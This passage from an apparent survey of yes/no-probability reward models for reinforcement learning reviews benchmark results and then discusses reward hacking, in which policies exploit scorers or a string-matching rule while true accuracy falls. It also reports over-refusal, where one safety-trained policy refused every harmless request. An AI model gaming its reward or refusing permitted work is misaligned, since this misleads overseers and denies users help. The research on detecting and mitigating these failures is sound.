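Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B on the log-odds from their reasoning scorer. The policy wrote four replies to each prompt without seeing the criterion attached to it, and the scorer judged each reply on that criterion. A second run used the Bradley-Terry model described earlier. A separate experiment trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the one-token scorer.

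| Policy | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 44.0 | 67.6 | 9.38 |
| Trained with the reasoning scorer | 55.6 | 70.3 | 9.50 |
| Trained with the Bradley-Terry model | 47.5 | 67.4 | 9.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct before training | 5.7 | 52.5 | 8.29 |
| Trained with the one-token scorer | 11.9 | 59.2 | 9.17 |

Language models judge the replies in all three benchmarks. Arena Hard v2 has 500 difficult questions, mainly on coding and maths, and compares each answer with one from OpenAI's o3-mini, whose score is set at 50. Training with the reasoning scorer raised the Qwen policy's score by 11.6 points, more than three times the gain from the Bradley-Terry model. Wang and colleagues didn't use the benchmark's optional correction for style because they found its results hard to reproduce, so better formatting may account for part of the gain.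 It probably doesn't account for most of it, because the Bradley-Terry model tended to favour elaborate replies more than the reasoning scorer did, yet produced the smaller gain.

The comparison doesn't show what the log-odds formula contributed, because the two scorers had different base models and were trained on different labels, and only one reasoned before scoring. No run replaced log-odds with P(Yes).

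The Llama result can't be compared directly with the Qwen results either. Wang and colleagues attribute Llama's lower final scores to the scorer's lack of reasoning, but Llama started 38 points behind on Arena Hard and, unlike Qwen3-32B, doesn't reason at length before it replies. Llama gained more than Qwen on WildBench and MT-Bench, perhaps because it had more room to improve. No Llama run used a Bradley-Terry model. The experiment does show that a one-token scorer can improve a 70-billion-parameter policy on three benchmarks.

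Pointwise scoring doesn't seem to hurt policy training. Song and colleagues report that their pointwise scorer, which writes out a grade, led to better policies than pairwise judges did.

### Is a probability better than a verdict?

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared a binary verdict with a graded score as rewards for the same policy. The verifier received the question, the last step of the reply and an expert's reference answer, and judged whether the reply matched the reference. Having the reference made its task easier than that of most scorers in this field. The binary reward was 1 or 0. The graded reward was the probability of "Yes" after a positive verdict, and 1 minus the probability of "No" after a negative one.

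The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and one of the verifiers was a model of the same size. Su and colleagues trained it on 160,000 judgements that the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had made about a policy's replies. They also tried the large model itself as the verifier. On 6,000 college-level questions from subjects such as medicine, law and economics, the policy answered 15.0% correctly before training. Afterwards it scored as follows:

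| Training algorithm | Verifier | Reward is the verdict | Reward is the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 7B | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE | 72B | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| RLOO | 7B | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| RLOO | 72B | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 30.3 | 28.8 |

Using the probability as the reward instead of the verdict improved results by 2 to 4 points with REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest of the three algorithms, and with RLOO, which compares each reply with the average of the others to the same prompt. With REINFORCE++, it made no difference or did slightly worse. On school maths, the two rewards always gave results within one point of each other. Su and colleagues suggest that matching a maths answer with its reference is easy, so the verifier's probability is close to 0 or 1 and differs little from its verdict. When the reference is a sentence or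 two of free text, more cases are doubtful, and the probability can give them partial credit.

The large model that labelled the small verifier's training data also graded the final test, so some of the policy's progress could come from learning that model's tendencies, though its grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

Su and colleagues normalise rewards over a whole batch, which contains replies to different prompts, so a constant that differed from prompt to prompt wouldn't cancel as it does in GRPO. The reference answer probably helps, because it gives the score much the same meaning for every question.

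### Adding up many questions

An early use of yes-or-no probabilities in training a chatbot came from OpenAI. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot to refuse harmful requests politely without refusing harmless ones. They broke this policy down into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of a reply, based on its "yes" and "no" tokens. The reward added these estimates to the score of an ordinary reward model that had learned only about helpfulness:

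$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a probability for one statement, or for a category such as "ideal reply" that combines several statements. The weights $w_i$ are fitted to synthetic replies whose correct order follows from the written rules. For every pair, the fitting penalises weights that don't give the better reply a score at least 1 point higher.

Suppose a user asks for something harmful. With only two statements, a weight of 5 for refusing and a weight of −2 for judgmental language, three replies might score as follows:

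| Reply | Helpfulness score | P(refuses) | P(judgmental) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 5.34 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 3.65 |
| Harmful instructions | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.00 |

The helpfulness score alone would rank the harmful reply first. The two probabilities reverse the order, and each reply scores more than 1 above the next, so no penalty applies. Because a probability can't exceed 1, no single statement can change the total by more than its weight.

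The real system used 18 to 23 of these probabilities, depending on whether the policy should comply, refuse, or decline with empathy. Mu and colleagues needed only 518 hand-labelled replies, which they used to adjust the grader's prompts. They then trained the policy with PPO. In tests where human evaluators didn't know which model had written a reply, the results were:

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
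|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is low if either is low. Training with the rules produced slightly fewer safe replies than training with the human data, but avoided most of the unnecessary refusals seen with the human data. The gain over helpfulness training alone looks small here, but it was much larger on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. According to a separate moderation model, the share of safe replies to those prompts rose from 73.7% with helpfulness training alone to 95.9% with the rules.

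The grader's accuracy on the hand-labelled statements rose with its size, from 44% for the smallest of four models to 68%, 75% and then 94% for the largest. When Mu and colleagues trained policies with graders of different sizes, safety stayed about the same, but larger graders led to fewer unnecessary refusals. A policy trained with a weak grader seems to learn to refuse without learning when refusal is appropriate.

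Mu and colleagues avoided using the ratings to label data for another reward model, as Li and colleagues later did, because a reward model trained on such labels may not learn all of the rules.

### Image and video generators

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained image and video generators on the probability of the word "yes". Their main scorer was pairwise: it compared a new image with a reference made from the same prompt and chosen from the generator's best samples, and "yes" meant that the new image was better. They also built a pointwise version, which took a single image and used "yes" to mean high quality.

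With scorers of 8 billion parameters, human evaluators rated how well the images matched their prompts on a scale up to 100:

| Scorer | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, scalar head | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| Pointwise, probability of "yes" | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| Pairwise, probability of "yes" | 73.0 | 81.6 |

Replacing the scalar head with the probability of "yes" added 0.8 and 0.3 points. The size of the scorer made a much larger difference. The pairwise scorer raised Seedream 3.0's rating from 74.1 to 74.9 with 1 billion parameters, and to 84.8 with 26 billion.

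The 2-billion-parameter scorer was more accurate than the 4-billion-parameter one on pairs like those in their training data (69.4% versus 65.4%), but the larger scorer led to a better Seedream policy. Accuracy on pairs from other datasets better predicted the final result, probably because a policy in training keeps producing images unlike the ones the scorer learned from.

Wu and colleagues treat the variance of the rewards late in training as a sign of whether the generator is exploiting the scorer. The rewards from small scorers converged to nearly the same high value, which they interpret as a collapse into uniform images, while the rewards from the largest scorer kept varying. They conclude that large scorers resist exploitation. This evidence is indirect, because rewards can also converge when most of the images have become good, and a probability near 1 leaves little room for variation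 even when the images differ. The rising human ratings are better evidence that the larger scorers gave more useful rewards.

### When the score rises but the replies don't improve

A policy trained on a reward model for long enough can reach higher scores by producing replies that the model scores too highly, a problem called over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Multi-Reward Hacking* formally defines a reward as "hackable" if, for some pair of policies, one has the higher average score and the other has the higher true quality. For example, if one policy averages a score of 0.85 and is right 70% of the time, and another averages 0.95 and is right 60% of the time, training on the score would favour the second policy even though it is less accurate.

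As the policy moves away from its starting point, the reward model's score typically keeps rising, while true quality rises at first, then peaks and falls. Gao and colleagues reported this pattern in a 2022 study, which *Better Call Reward* (2026) summarises. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes the decline to the limits of the reward model's training data. The further the policy moves, the less its replies resemble that data.

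*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same pattern in a more recent experiment with a language model as the judge. A policy trained on the GSM8K maths problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge graded its solutions from 1 to 5. The grades rose sharply, but the policy's accuracy on test problems peaked early, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The reward was a written grade rather than a token's logit, but the logit for "Yes" from the same small model would probably be no harder to exploit.

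Like other judges, a token-logit reward model can be led to answer "Yes" to replies that don't deserve it, and a policy can find such replies during training without anyone intending it. The choice of reward affects how long training keeps pushing the policy toward higher scores. With sampled verdicts, GRPO stops learning from a prompt once every reply gets a "Yes". With log-odds or P(Yes), dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages, so training keeps pushing the score up after the differences stop being useful.

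Wang and colleagues argue that asking about one specific criterion reduces reward hacking, because the score depends less on features that merely accompany good replies. Evidence for this comes from their scorer's accuracy on pairs where the wrong reply looks better. But they report benchmark results for the finished policies, not how the score and true quality changed during training, so the experiment doesn't show whether or when over-optimisation began.

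Human labels alone don't prevent the problem. In their first run with human safety data, Mu and colleagues got a policy that had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the test. The comparison data contained too few examples in which a needless refusal was ranked below another reply. Checking answers with ordinary code can fail too. Su and colleagues trained policies on 20,000 to 100,000 questions, using a rule that looked for the reference answer in the reply. Accuracy on the college-level questions fell from 26.2% to 16.9% as the training data grew. With verdicts from the 7B verifier instead, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0%. Su and colleagues don't explain the decline, but it is what one would expect if the policy was learning to satisfy the rule rather than to answer correctly.

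### Which safeguards helped

The most common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, based on a measure of difference called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Su and colleagues subtract it from the normalised reward:

$$\tilde r \;-\; \beta\,\log\frac{\pi(\text{reply}\mid\text{prompt})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{reply}\mid\text{prompt})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. They set $\beta$ to 0.01, the same value that worked best for Wang and colleagues' policy. If training has made each token in a 500-token reply 10% more probable, the logarithm is about 48 and the penalty is 0.48, which cancels almost half of an advantage of 1. A larger $\beta$ protects more but also limits real improvement.

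In the GSM8K experiment, a KL penalty kept the judge's grades at a more reasonable level and prevented the worst of the exploitation. Gradient regularisation, which discourages large gradients during training, had the same effects and led to higher final accuracy. With gradient regularisation, a weaker judge produced as good a policy as a stronger judge did without it. Gradients also grew when the exploitation began, which could serve as a warning. Both the method and the warning sign could mislead with some reward functions, according to the paper.

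The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes several other safeguards for image generators. One adjusts the penalty according to how uncertain the reward is. Another penalises the generator for giving a low probability to the kinds of images that are common in real data, so that it can still make them after training. The survey reports that the second method worked in industrial experiments that used over a million GPU hours and included 10,000 human evaluations.

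All of these methods slow or limit the exploitation, but a developer still needs a measure other than the reward to detect it. In the GSM8K experiment, that measure was a set of test problems with known answers. When there are no known answers, developers usually use human ratings instead, but *Better Call Reward* warns that in law, readers without legal training can be fooled by the same replies that exploit the reward function.
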